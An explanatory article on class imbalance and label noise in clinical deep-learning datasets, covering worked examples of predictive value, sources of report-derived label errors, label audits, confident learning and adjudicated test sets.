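# Class imbalance and label noise in clinical deep learning

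## What class imbalance and label noise are, and why clinical data have both

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a network that recognises pneumonia, engineers collect thousands of X-rays with a diagnosis for each, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match those diagnoses. Researchers train such networks on medical images (X-rays, CT scans, photographs of skin, slides of tissue) and on physiological signals such as the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. Two defects in clinical data make these networks perform worse: class imbalance, where some diagnoses have far more training examples than others, and label noise, where some recorded diagnoses are wrong. Most clinical datasets have both, and even a small amount of label noise is very harmful when a disease is rare.

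### Training a classifier

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, the class that someone recorded for it. In deep learning, the classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each input, the network produces a probability for every class, such as 0.7 for a harmless mole, 0.2 for melanoma and 0.1 for everything else. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so for these images the network gives a separate probability that each finding is present.

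A loss function measures how far these probabilities lie from the labels. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded class:

loss = −log p(recorded class)

The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. After each small batch of examples, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and it repeats this over the whole dataset many times. Plain training means this procedure with no correction for imbalance or noise.

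The loss is averaged over examples, so a class with fifty times as many examples as another has roughly fifty times the influence. The formula also uses the recorded class, even when it is wrong. If a network gives a melanoma a 99% probability of being melanoma, but the lesion is wrongly recorded as a mole, the loss is large and training adjusts the network's weights towards the wrong label.

Developers divide their data into three sets, all of which can contain wrong labels. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new patients.

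### Ten thousand films

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 chest films (1%) show a certain disease. The hospital's labeling method is correct for 90% of the diseased films and 95% of the healthy ones. Comparing the labels with the truth gives a four-cell table.

| | Label: diseased | Label: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: diseased | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Truth: healthy | 495 false positives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |
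| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased films that the method labels diseased, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of healthy films that it labels healthy, here 9,405 of 9,900. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of positive labels that are right, here 90 of 585, or 15%. The same table can be used for a finished classifier, with its predictions in place of the labels. Summary measures such as balanced accuracy and AUROC are based on the same quantities.

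Only 505 of the 10,000 labels, about 5%, are wrong, but 495 of the 585 positive labels, or 85%, belong to healthy patients. A network trained on these labels would therefore get most of its examples of the disease from films of healthy patients. Its examples of health would be almost all correct, with 10 errors in 9,415.

The healthy group is so large that a small fraction of it swamps the diseased group. If π is the share of patients with the disease,

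positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Keeping the same labelling method and changing only π gives these results:

| Share of films with the disease | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels among the positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 85% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 5% |

The overall error rate is a poor guide to label quality for a rare disease because it is lowest where the positive labels are worst. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even a method that detected all 100 diseased films would get 83% of its positive labels wrong. Specificity would have to reach 99.1% for half of the positive labels to be right.

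Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, ran a close relative of this example as a simulation. They also took 10,000 cases, with the disease in 10% of them, and imagined a language model producing the labels from written reports. With perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity, the labels contain 1,000 true positives and 900 false ones. A flawless diagnostic model, scored against those labels, then appears to have a sensitivity of about 53%, because it "misses" 900 patients who were never ill. (The paper's abstract ties this figure to 95% specificity, but its results section and the arithmetic both give 90%; at 95% the figure would be 69%.)

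### Class imbalance

The standard measure of class imbalance is the imbalance ratio, the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. HAM10000, a widely used public collection of skin photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier), has seven classes. *A novel framework of multiclass skin lesion recognition from dermoscopic images* lists 6,705 ordinary moles in the largest class, 1,113 melanomas, and 115 dermatofibromas (harmless fibrous lumps) in the smallest, which gives an imbalance ratio of about 58. A program that labeled every photograph an ordinary mole would be right about two-thirds of the time.

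The ratio doesn't show how many rare examples a dataset contains. *Double-Condensing Attention Condenser* describes another skin collection, from a public competition in 2020, with 584 malignant lesions among 33,126 images. Its ratio is about 56, close to HAM10000's, but its rare class has five times as many examples. There is also no natural threshold at which imbalance begins. *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* (2026), a review, sets the threshold at three to one by its own convention.

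When a dataset has dozens of classes, a few common ones usually hold most of the examples and many rare ones share the rest. Researchers call this distribution long-tailed. Imbalance can also occur within a single class. A "breast cancer" class may have many examples overall but very few of an aggressive subtype. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, warn that good overall scores can conceal failure on such subgroups.

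The simplest cause of class imbalance is that most diseases are rare, so most people who have a scan do not have the disease in question. Referral then changes the proportions, sometimes strongly. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes images from two groups of patients, neither of which resembles the general population. One group attended a specialist centre in Vienna for people at high risk of melanoma, and many of them had numerous moles or a family history of the disease. The other attended a primary-care practice in Queensland, Australia, and typically had severe sun damage.

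Referral and selection can reduce an imbalance as well as increase it. Dermatologists mostly photograph lesions that worry them, so ordinary moles are underrepresented in photographic archives. In *The SLICE-3D dataset*, Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this bias by cropping individual lesions from whole-body photographs, which yielded more than 400,000 lesions from a little over a thousand patients at seven centres. Such a dataset is closer to what a camera would capture in practice, but cancers make up a very small share of it.

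Rare cases are also hard to collect. HAM10000 drew on twenty years of images from two sites, some of them scanned from old photographic slides. Before its release, the main public archive of such images held 13,786, of which 12,893 showed moles or melanomas and fewer than 900 showed all other skin conditions combined. Rare cases also need specialist labelling, which is slow and expensive. Borra and colleagues report that outlining a single complex tumour, such as one in the pancreas, can take more than an hour.

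### Label noise

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, define label noise as errors in the recorded labels, so that the observed label and the true class differ. The noise rate is the share of examples with such an error. A fuller description is the transition matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. For the ten thousand films it is:

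| | Label: diseased | Label: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: diseased | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truth: healthy | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each row adds up to 1. The noise rate is the average of the classes' error rates, weighted by class frequency: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0505. The matrix holds more information than the noise rate, because many different matrices can give the same rate. Researchers distinguish types of label noise by the form of the matrix.

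Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over all the other classes. With seven classes and a noise rate of 12%, each of the six wrong classes receives 2% of the examples. Data-entry slips and annotator fatigue can produce roughly symmetric noise. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, a study of physiological signals, attributes random errors to fatigue. Symmetric noise still affects small classes more than large ones. If HAM10000 had symmetric noise at 12%, about 198 other lesions would be labelled "dermatofibroma", alongside 101 real dermatofibromas that kept the label. Two thirds of the dermatofibroma labels would be wrong, while almost all the mole labels would be correct.

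Asymmetric noise mislabels examples of one class as particular other classes, usually ones that look similar. The standard example is a melanoma recorded as a mole. Borra and colleagues give another from cancer pathology, the systematic confusion of high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue) with invasive cancer. This kind of error can remove many examples from a rare class while barely changing a large one. If a tenth of the melanomas in HAM10000 were recorded as moles, the 111 mislabelled images would make up about 1% of the collection and under 2% of everything labelled "mole". In *Stochastic co-teaching for training neural networks with unknown levels of label noise*, de Vos, Jansen and Išgum (2023) added artificial noise that imitated observer bias by replacing labels with the neighbouring class. They point out that the noise rate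 must stay below 50%, because above that most examples of a class carry the wrong label and the data no longer support the right one.

Both types depend only on the true class. In instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error also depends on the individual image or recording. P(label | true class) becomes P(label | true class, image), so each image in effect has its own transition matrix. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Typicality- and instance-dependent label noise-combating*, give examples involving polyps, growths in the bowel that doctors photograph during colonoscopy. A beginner mislabelled a small, untypical polyp, and both the beginner and an expert mislabelled a blurred one, judged against laboratory examination of the tissue. Instance-dependent noise is probably the most realistic of the three types. It is hard to correct because the mislabelled images are concentrated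 among those that would be difficult for a network to classify even if it were trained with correct labels.

### Where wrong labels come from

Large imaging datasets usually have report-derived labels, which software extracts from the reports that radiologists wrote during ordinary care. People rarely label the images directly. Errors enter both when the radiologist writes the report and when the software processes it.

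Radiologists write reports to answer a colleague's question, not to list everything visible. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters on 1,000 chest X-ray studies. One group of radiologists labelled the images and another labelled only the reports. In 239 studies, the image readers found an abnormality but the report readers did not, and in 194 studies, only the report readers found one. The image readers marked a medical device or foreign body in 186 studies, compared with 81 for the report readers. Most of the disagreement came from findings that the reporting radiologists had reasonably left out because they called for no action, such as a known catheter, an unchanged shadow or an old patient's worn spine.

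A finding that the report doesn't mention then gets a negative label. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for a competition that used 142,928 chest films from the Spanish collection PadChest as training data. A radiologist matched PadChest's report-derived terms to 30 categories. A film counted as positive for a category if at least one of its terms matched, and as negative otherwise. Some films that are negative for all 30 categories therefore still show an abnormality outside the list, and the organisers caution against treating all-negative films as normal. *VisualCheXbert* (2021), a study of the gap between report labels and image labels, also notes that blank labels are usually converted to negatives.

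The software adds its own errors. Older programs rely on keywords and hand-written grammar rules, and have trouble with double negatives and phrases such as "possible pneumonia". *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, gives another example, "removal of a tracheal tube", which names a device that is no longer there. Language models now avoid most of these errors. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1. A rule-based program scored 0.81, eight radiologists together scored 0.92, and the best language models scored 0.98.

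Those reports followed a fixed template, which makes extraction easier, and the labels were judged against the report text, so even labels with a perfect score would repeat the radiologist's omissions. Uncertainty is also easily lost during extraction. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted labels from reports on arm and hand X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but it identified only some of the cases that human readers had marked as uncertain.

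Billing codes are another easily obtained substitute for a diagnosis. Hospitals enter them to be paid, so a code may stand for a disease that the doctor only suspected when ordering a test, and a real condition that doesn't affect the bill may have no code. In some datasets, the absence of a test is treated as evidence that the patient doesn't have the disease. Kurtansky and colleagues call the labels of lesions without a biopsy "weak", because those labels rest on the assumption that a lesion is benign if the clinician saw no reason to remove it.

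When people label the data directly, skill and attention vary. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 papers and found that the reported causes of label noise included fatigue, distraction, uneven expertise, crowdsourcing, data-entry errors and the removal of personal details from records. Unlike a tired annotator, one who misunderstands the definition of a class will make the same error every time, which produces asymmetric noise.

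### Mistakes and honest disagreement

All these definitions assume that each example has a true class. Often it does, and it can be determined using a reference standard, the most trustworthy source available for that class. For a polyp, the reference standard is examination of the tissue under a microscope. If an annotator labels a cancerous polyp harmless, the laboratory report shows that the label is wrong.

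De Vos and colleagues note that diseases often follow a spectrum, with borderline cases that are open to observer bias. Heart enlargement and bone thinning, for example, are matters of degree. Olatunji and colleagues found that when a heart was borderline, the radiologist writing the report tended to mention enlargement to be safe, while the one labelling the image tended not to mark it. They differed because they put the boundary in different places, not because either had overlooked something. Outright errors, usually from fatigue, were rare in the cases that the study's experts reviewed.

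Such disagreement is common. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites a study of chest X-rays in which kappa, a measure of agreement between readers, ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding. Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Wei and colleagues report variability of 5% to 40% within and between observers, depending on the specialty and dataset. These figures measure disagreement rather than the rate of label noise, since two readers can also agree on the wrong answer.

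Disagreements between readers do give a minimum number of errors, provided that a true answer exists. For part of their test data, Dong and colleagues had two radiologists search 159 films for six uncommon findings, and the two gave opposite answers on 53. One of them must have been wrong each time, so at least 53 of the 318 readings, or 17%, were errors. The organisers had picked these films because they were likely to contain rare findings, so the error rate in everyday reading should be lower. A third radiologist, with 21 years of experience, reviewed the 53 disputed films and confirmed a finding in 49.

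A casting vote of that kind produces a usable label, but whether the label is correct depends on the finding. When the dispute is about where to draw a line on a continuous scale, a third opinion doesn't settle it, and the noise rate has no definite value until somebody fixes the line. Tschandl and colleagues avoided the problem in HAM10000 by excluding such cases, among them lesions whose pathology report read "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". This made the remaining labels cleaner, but the dataset contains no examples of lesions about which a pathologist was unsure for a network to train on.

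## Measuring imbalance and label errors before training

An audit before training measures, separately for each class, how many independent examples there are and how often the recorded labels are wrong. It makes sense to start with counting, which takes almost no effort, and to have experts re-read examples last.

### Counting patients

ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal chest films from 30,805 patients. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, found that the 43% of patients with more than one film supply 84% of the images. About 10% of the images come from 151 patients who each have more than 50 films. Many of these patients were probably in intensive care and had daily X-rays that changed little from one to the next. Thirty such films of one person with a rare disease give a network far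 less information about the disease than films of thirty people. The imbalance ratio is therefore worth calculating by both image and patient. For heart and brain recordings, the patient is also the unit to count, rather than the heartbeat or segment.

The unit used for counting can change which class is larger. Microscope slides are too big for a network to process whole, so developers cut them into small patches. *A loss-based patch label denoising method for improving whole-slide image analysis* (Ashraf, Quiñones Robles and colleagues, 2022) used training data from stomach biopsies that had more slides with dysplasia than with cancer (220 against 174), but fewer patches (21,881 against 26,855). The imbalance ratio between the largest and smallest of the four classes was 3.4 in slides and 5.9 in patches, partly because benign slides yielded patches from all their tissue and the others only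 from regions that a pathologist had outlined.

When a collection has no patient identifiers, a search for near duplicates is the best substitute. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning collections of skin images, counts two images as near duplicates if one is a transformed copy of the other or if both show the same lesion, even from different angles.

### Subtypes hidden inside a class

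A class with many patients can still contain a rare subtype that the labels don't distinguish. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this in ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax class in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a drain. About 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain. A network trained on the collection had an AUROC of 0.87 for the whole class, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network therefore performed worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

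An expert can list such subtypes in advance and label them in a sample. This showed that a hip-fracture network with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% had a sensitivity of 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures. The method only finds subtypes that the expert thinks of. An expert can also look for patterns in a preliminary model's mistakes, which is how the chest drains were identified, but a very rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to show a pattern.

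Software can do part of the searching by grouping images that a network represents similarly. An expert then inspects the groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner's team tried this on the pneumothorax films, drains appeared in 84% of the low-error group and 17% of the high-error group. The same technique did not separate any useful groups on MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a more elaborate version that combines a classifier's predictions with image features from a separate, general-purpose model. They divided each dataset into 15 groups. For a classifier of enlarged hearts, accuracy was below 60% in some groups and near 90% in most. Dividing the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex exposed no gap that large. In a skin-lesion dataset, the classifier was right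 only 5% of the time on a group of 17 malignant and 721 benign lesions, so it must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant.

A search that finds no weak group is only limited evidence that none exists. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in how an image was acquired. The network's own features may then fail to separate a subgroup that differs in that way. Features from an outside model, as in Bissoto's study, should be less affected.

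### Tracing how each label was made

For each class, the auditor should record who or what produced the label, from what material, and how blank and uncertain cases were handled. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes 377,110 radiographs from a Boston hospital. Two text-processing tools extracted their 14 labels from the radiologists' reports. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a similar collection of 224,316 radiographs from 65,240 patients at Stanford, in which each label can be positive, negative or uncertain. Anyone training a yes-or-no classifier on it has to decide how to handle the uncertain labels.

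Knowing how labels were made makes many of their errors predictable. The keyword software behind ChestX-ray14 didn't distinguish emphysema, a lung disease, from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the films in the emphysema class showed subcutaneous emphysema. For MURA, radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work, with no definition of either word, and many seem to have taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. They marked 92% of fractures abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. In the stomach biopsies, every patch inside an outlined cancer was labeled "malignant", including patches of benign tissue.

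### Re-reading a sample

To estimate the label error rate, experts re-read a sample of the films without seeing the recorded labels. For a rare disease, drawing a separate random sample from each recorded class, with one film per patient, works better than a simple random sample, which would contain few positives. If 6% of films are labelled positive, a simple random sample of 400 will include only about 24 positive films.

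The sample must include films labelled normal. MURA's own review of 100 studies labelled abnormal found degenerative disease in 35, which made it seem that the labels covered the condition. The missed cases were among the studies labelled normal, which the review left out.

Suppose that experts re-read 200 films labelled diseased and find 30 of the labels wrong, an error rate of 15%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of films and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

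[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval runs from about 11% to 21%. Three wrong labels among 20 films would also give an estimated error rate of 15%, but with an interval from 5% to 36%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many films.

Suppose also that the full collection has 10,000 films, and that the experts re-read 200 of those labelled healthy and find disease in four.

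| Recorded label | Films in collection | Re-read | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong labels in collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 600 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 90 |
| Healthy | 9,400 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 188 |

Pooling the samples gives 34 errors in 400 films, or 8.5%. That isn't the error rate of the collection, because half the re-read films have a positive label, compared with 6% of the whole. Each class's error rate has to count in proportion to the class's size in the collection:

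overall error rate = 0.06 × 15% + 0.94 × 2% = 2.8%

Re-reading shows how often a film with a given label truly has the disease, but the transition matrix contains the probability of each label given the true class, which can be calculated from the estimated counts. Of the estimated 698 diseased films, about 510 (73%) are labelled diseased and 188 (27%) are labelled healthy. Of the 9,302 healthy films, 90 (about 1%) are labelled diseased. The same calculation works with more classes.

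This estimate is uncertain mainly because it relies on only four errors among the healthy labels. The 95% interval for the error rate in that group is 0.8% to 5.0%, or about 70 to 470 missed cases in the collection. The share of diseased films with the right label could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 87%. Extra reading time is best spent on films labelled healthy, even though their error rate looks negligible.

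Readers make mistakes too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of everyday photographs, measured an annotator's reliability on control images whose true labels were known. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The study corrects for this with

true error rate = (observed rate − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c)

where f_w is the share of correct labels that the reader rejects and f_c the share of wrong labels that the reader accepts. A reader with that annotator's habits who found 15% of labels wrong would have missed some, and the corrected rate would be 21%. Among the healthy labels, false alarms are the greater danger. If a reader sees disease in 2% of healthy films, all four of the "missed" cases above could be the reader's own errors. A second reader, or preferably a reference standard such as a CT scan, should confirm them.

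### Cohen's kappa

When two experts read the same films, the simplest measure of agreement is the share on which they give the same answer. For a rare finding that share is always high, because both readers call almost every film negative. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader kept their own number of positives but assigned them at random.

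Suppose two readers each mark a finding as present on 20 of 1,000 films, but only five of those films are the same. They disagree on 30 films and agree on 970, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.97. By chance, both would mark "present" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both "absent" with probability 0.98 × 0.98, so the chance agreement, p_e, is 0.9608. Kappa is 0.0092 / 0.0392, or 0.23. If each reader had marked the finding on half the films and they had still disagreed on 30, kappa would be 0.94.

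The low score reflects real disagreement between the readers. When one reports the finding, the other agrees only a quarter of the time, so labels from either reader alone would be poor training data for that class. But the score rests on very few films. If the readers had agreed on two more of their positives, kappa would have risen to 0.34. Dong and colleagues gave raw counts for their rare findings rather than relying on chance-corrected measures alone, because these can be unstable when classes are very unequal. An audit report should give the counts behind every kappa.

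### Audits of public chest X-rays

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, re-read 50 films from each class of ChestX-ray14. He judged each label by two rules, a permissive one that accepted any film that could plausibly show the finding and a stricter one closer to clinical practice. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists marked whether they agreed with the labels of 120 films each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 per class across six classes. The table gives the share of labels that the readers accepted.

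| Recorded label | ChestX-ray14, permissive / strict rule (Oakden-Rayner) | MIMIC-CXR, reader 1 / 2 (Rafferty and Rajan) | CheXpert, reader 1 / 2 (Rafferty and Rajan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or no finding | 76% / 62% | 85% / 80% | 85% / 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% / 52% | 80% / 95% | 50% / 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% / 70% | 55% / 70% | 70% / 65% |
| Pneumonia | 60% / 50% | 45% / 40% | 35% / 15% |
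| Pneumothorax | 90% / 90% | 30% / 40% | 20% / 40% |

These results are poor for some of the most widely used datasets in medical AI. In ChestX-ray14, the emphysema label was right in only 14% of films, even by the permissive rule. The collection's creators had reported a positive predictive value of 100% for enlarged hearts, but they had tested the software on a different collection. The 90% for pneumothorax is also misleadingly high, because it fell to 60% among films without a drain.

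The samples are small, and the readers were not a perfect standard. Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists gave opposite answers on about a fifth of the films. The radiologists' overall agreement with the labels, between 49% and 59%, weights each class equally, so it doesn't estimate the error rate of either collection.

Most of the rejected labels seem to have been wrong. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert films, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. The labeling software had often missed a negation, for instance by extracting "pneumonia" from a sentence that ruled it out.

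*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) gives a different explanation for MIMIC-CXR, attributing disagreement between the labels and expert readings of the images to what radiologists choose to report rather than to faulty extraction. In a comparison of 2,160 cases, the experts saw an enlarged heart in 979 of the 1,998 studies labelled "No Finding". Kappa was only 0.011 for one label, though agreement was better for pleural effusion.

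Both explanations can be true, since misread words mostly produce false positives and omissions mostly produce false negatives. But they don't explain why Rafferty and Rajan's readers accepted at least 80% of the "No Finding" labels in the same collection. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with only 20 films. The two groups of experts probably used different thresholds for calling a heart enlarged, and readers who are shown a label and asked whether they agree may accept more labels than readers who record every finding.

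*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) found that the original labels in CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans, closely matched their reports, with an F1 score of 93.8% and a kappa of 0.923. New labels from the language model GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% and 0.940. These scores do not measure whether the labels match the images.

### Confident learning

Expert time is the main cost of an audit, so researchers have looked for ways to let software find suspicious labels. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, released with a free program called cleanlab. It compares each recorded label with the predictions of a network that hasn't seen that example:

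1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a network on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every example has a set of out-of-sample probabilities. A network can memorise the labels it trains on, so its predictions for its own training examples would reveal little.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the network gives to the class among examples recorded as belonging to it.
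3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. This is the example's likely class. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table of recorded class against likely class. Those whose likely class differs from the recorded one are the suspected errors.

The separate thresholds compensate for imbalance. A network usually gives a rare disease low probabilities, so films recorded as diseased might average only 0.40 for disease, while films recorded as healthy average 0.97 for "healthy". If a film recorded as healthy gets a 0.45 probability of disease, it counts as likely diseased because 0.45 is above the 0.40 threshold. Taking the most probable class would miss this film, since "healthy" is still more probable.

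For the 10,000 films above, the table might look like this:

| Recorded label | Likely diseased | Likely healthy | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 340 | 60 | 200 |
| Healthy | 160 | 7,840 | 1,400 |

The method then scales each row to the full size of the recorded class. Among the diseased labels, 60 of the 400 counted films are suspect, which scales to 90 of 600. Among the healthy labels, 160 of 8,000 scales to 188 of 9,400. Dividing the scaled counts by the estimated size of each true class gives the transition matrix, as it did with the re-read sample.

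I chose these numbers to match.

With real data, the two estimates can differ widely because confident learning has no independent source of true labels. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and it counts a label as wrong when the network confidently predicts a different class.

When the method flags a hard case of a rare disease, the error is often in the network's prediction rather than the label. For example, a network that has learned to identify pneumothorax by the chest drain may give a correctly labelled pneumothorax film with no drain a 0.98 probability of being healthy. This is above the healthy threshold of 0.97, so the method flags the label as an error. The class thresholds don't prevent this, because they correct for low confidence across a whole class, not for errors on one kind of case. Deleting the flagged films without looking at them would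 remove the untreated patients from the training data.

Consistent label errors are harder to detect by comparing labels with a network's predictions. If most films labelled "emphysema" show air under the skin, the network learns to predict "emphysema" from that sign. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so the method flags few of them.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known collections of everyday images, text and sound, none of them medical. They showed each flagged example to five crowd workers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, implying an error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten collections. The share of flagged labels that were wrong varied widely, and was only 54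 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a fairly clean set of small photographs.

For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, flagged and confirmed errors made up 6% of the 50,000 images. Experts then reviewed a sample that included 1,000 unflagged images and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because 89% of the collection was unflagged, weighting the two rates by each group's share of the images raises the estimate to nearly 20%, about three times the original figure.

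Later tests also found that confident learning tends to underestimate label errors, by an amount that depends on the data. On photograph collections, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that its estimates were 70% to 101% of the true error rate in most tests. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared it with a review of 40,000 scanned documents, in which 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, and its default settings found less than a quarter of the bad labels. In medical imaging, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) likewise observed that it misses many errors in exchange for few false alarms.

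Flagged labels are still much more likely to be wrong than unflagged ones, so the method helps decide which examples an expert should read first and which labels to correct. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample that includes unflagged examples.

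## Building a test set and choosing performance measures

Expert labels are expensive and are best used on the test set. A network can often learn a class from training data with random label errors, as long as correct examples outnumber wrong ones, because the errors partly cancel out. In a test set, every wrong label directly changes the score. A test set is also much smaller, so experts can read all of it. In the CXR-LT 2026 challenge, Dong and colleagues used labels derived from reports for training, but had radiologists review the labels for the 1,400 films in their main test set.

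Randall and Heisenberg (2026) point out in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* that researchers have developed many methods for training on unreliable labels but very few for evaluating on them. Their example is a network that predicts flooding. The map used to test it left out water hidden under clouds, so the network's correct predictions of water there counted as mistakes. Its measured precision was only 0.52.

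### Adjudication by several readers

When no biopsy or blood test can settle the true class, the usual substitute is adjudication, in which several experts label each case independently and an agreed procedure resolves their disagreements. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists marked each finding on 650 chest films as negative, uncertain or positive, and a senior radiologist decided the cases on which they differed. The radiologists saw neither the report nor the patient's history, so they could not copy the report's omissions. The CXR-LT test labels are less independent because the radiologists who checked them started from findings already extracted from reports.

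*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used a stricter protocol on 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. A radiologist and two trainees graded each knee for osteoarthritis on a five-step scale, without seeing the existing labels, any AI predictions or each other's grades. Ten extra films, chosen to include more borderline knees, discouraged them from treating every case as a clear yes or no. If all three grades fell on the same side of the line between healthy and diseased, that side became the label. The readers discussed the remaining films at a meeting.

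In the public labels, 25 of these knees were healthy and 25 diseased. The panel's three experts put 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade between the two. The researchers were using the films to test whether an AI assistant helped 51 school students to label them. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant when scored against the public labels. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the panel's labels on the 27 films that the panel could place, and the main analysis couldn't distinguish that gain from chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 doubtful films.

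The panel's labels weren't certain either. Before the meeting, kappa for the yes-or-no question was only 0.38, and at the meeting the panel sometimes gave different labels to films with identical sets of grades. A tie-breaking rule fixed in advance would have prevented that. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's decision is one more expert opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. Test-set builders should therefore keep every reader's original answer as well as the final label.

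### Keeping patients apart

All the images and recordings of one patient must go into the same set. Two chest films of the same person share rib shape, old scars and perhaps a pacemaker. If one film is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network can classify the second correctly by recognising the person, which won't help with new patients. Developers should divide the patients into sets before cutting slides into patches or recordings into heartbeats.

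Dong and colleagues drew their main test set from part of the same Spanish collection as their training set, so they removed overlaps by both patient and study. Baltay and colleagues didn't cross-check patient identifiers between the data for their AI assistant and their test films, and acknowledge that one of a person's knees could have been in the first set and the other in the second.

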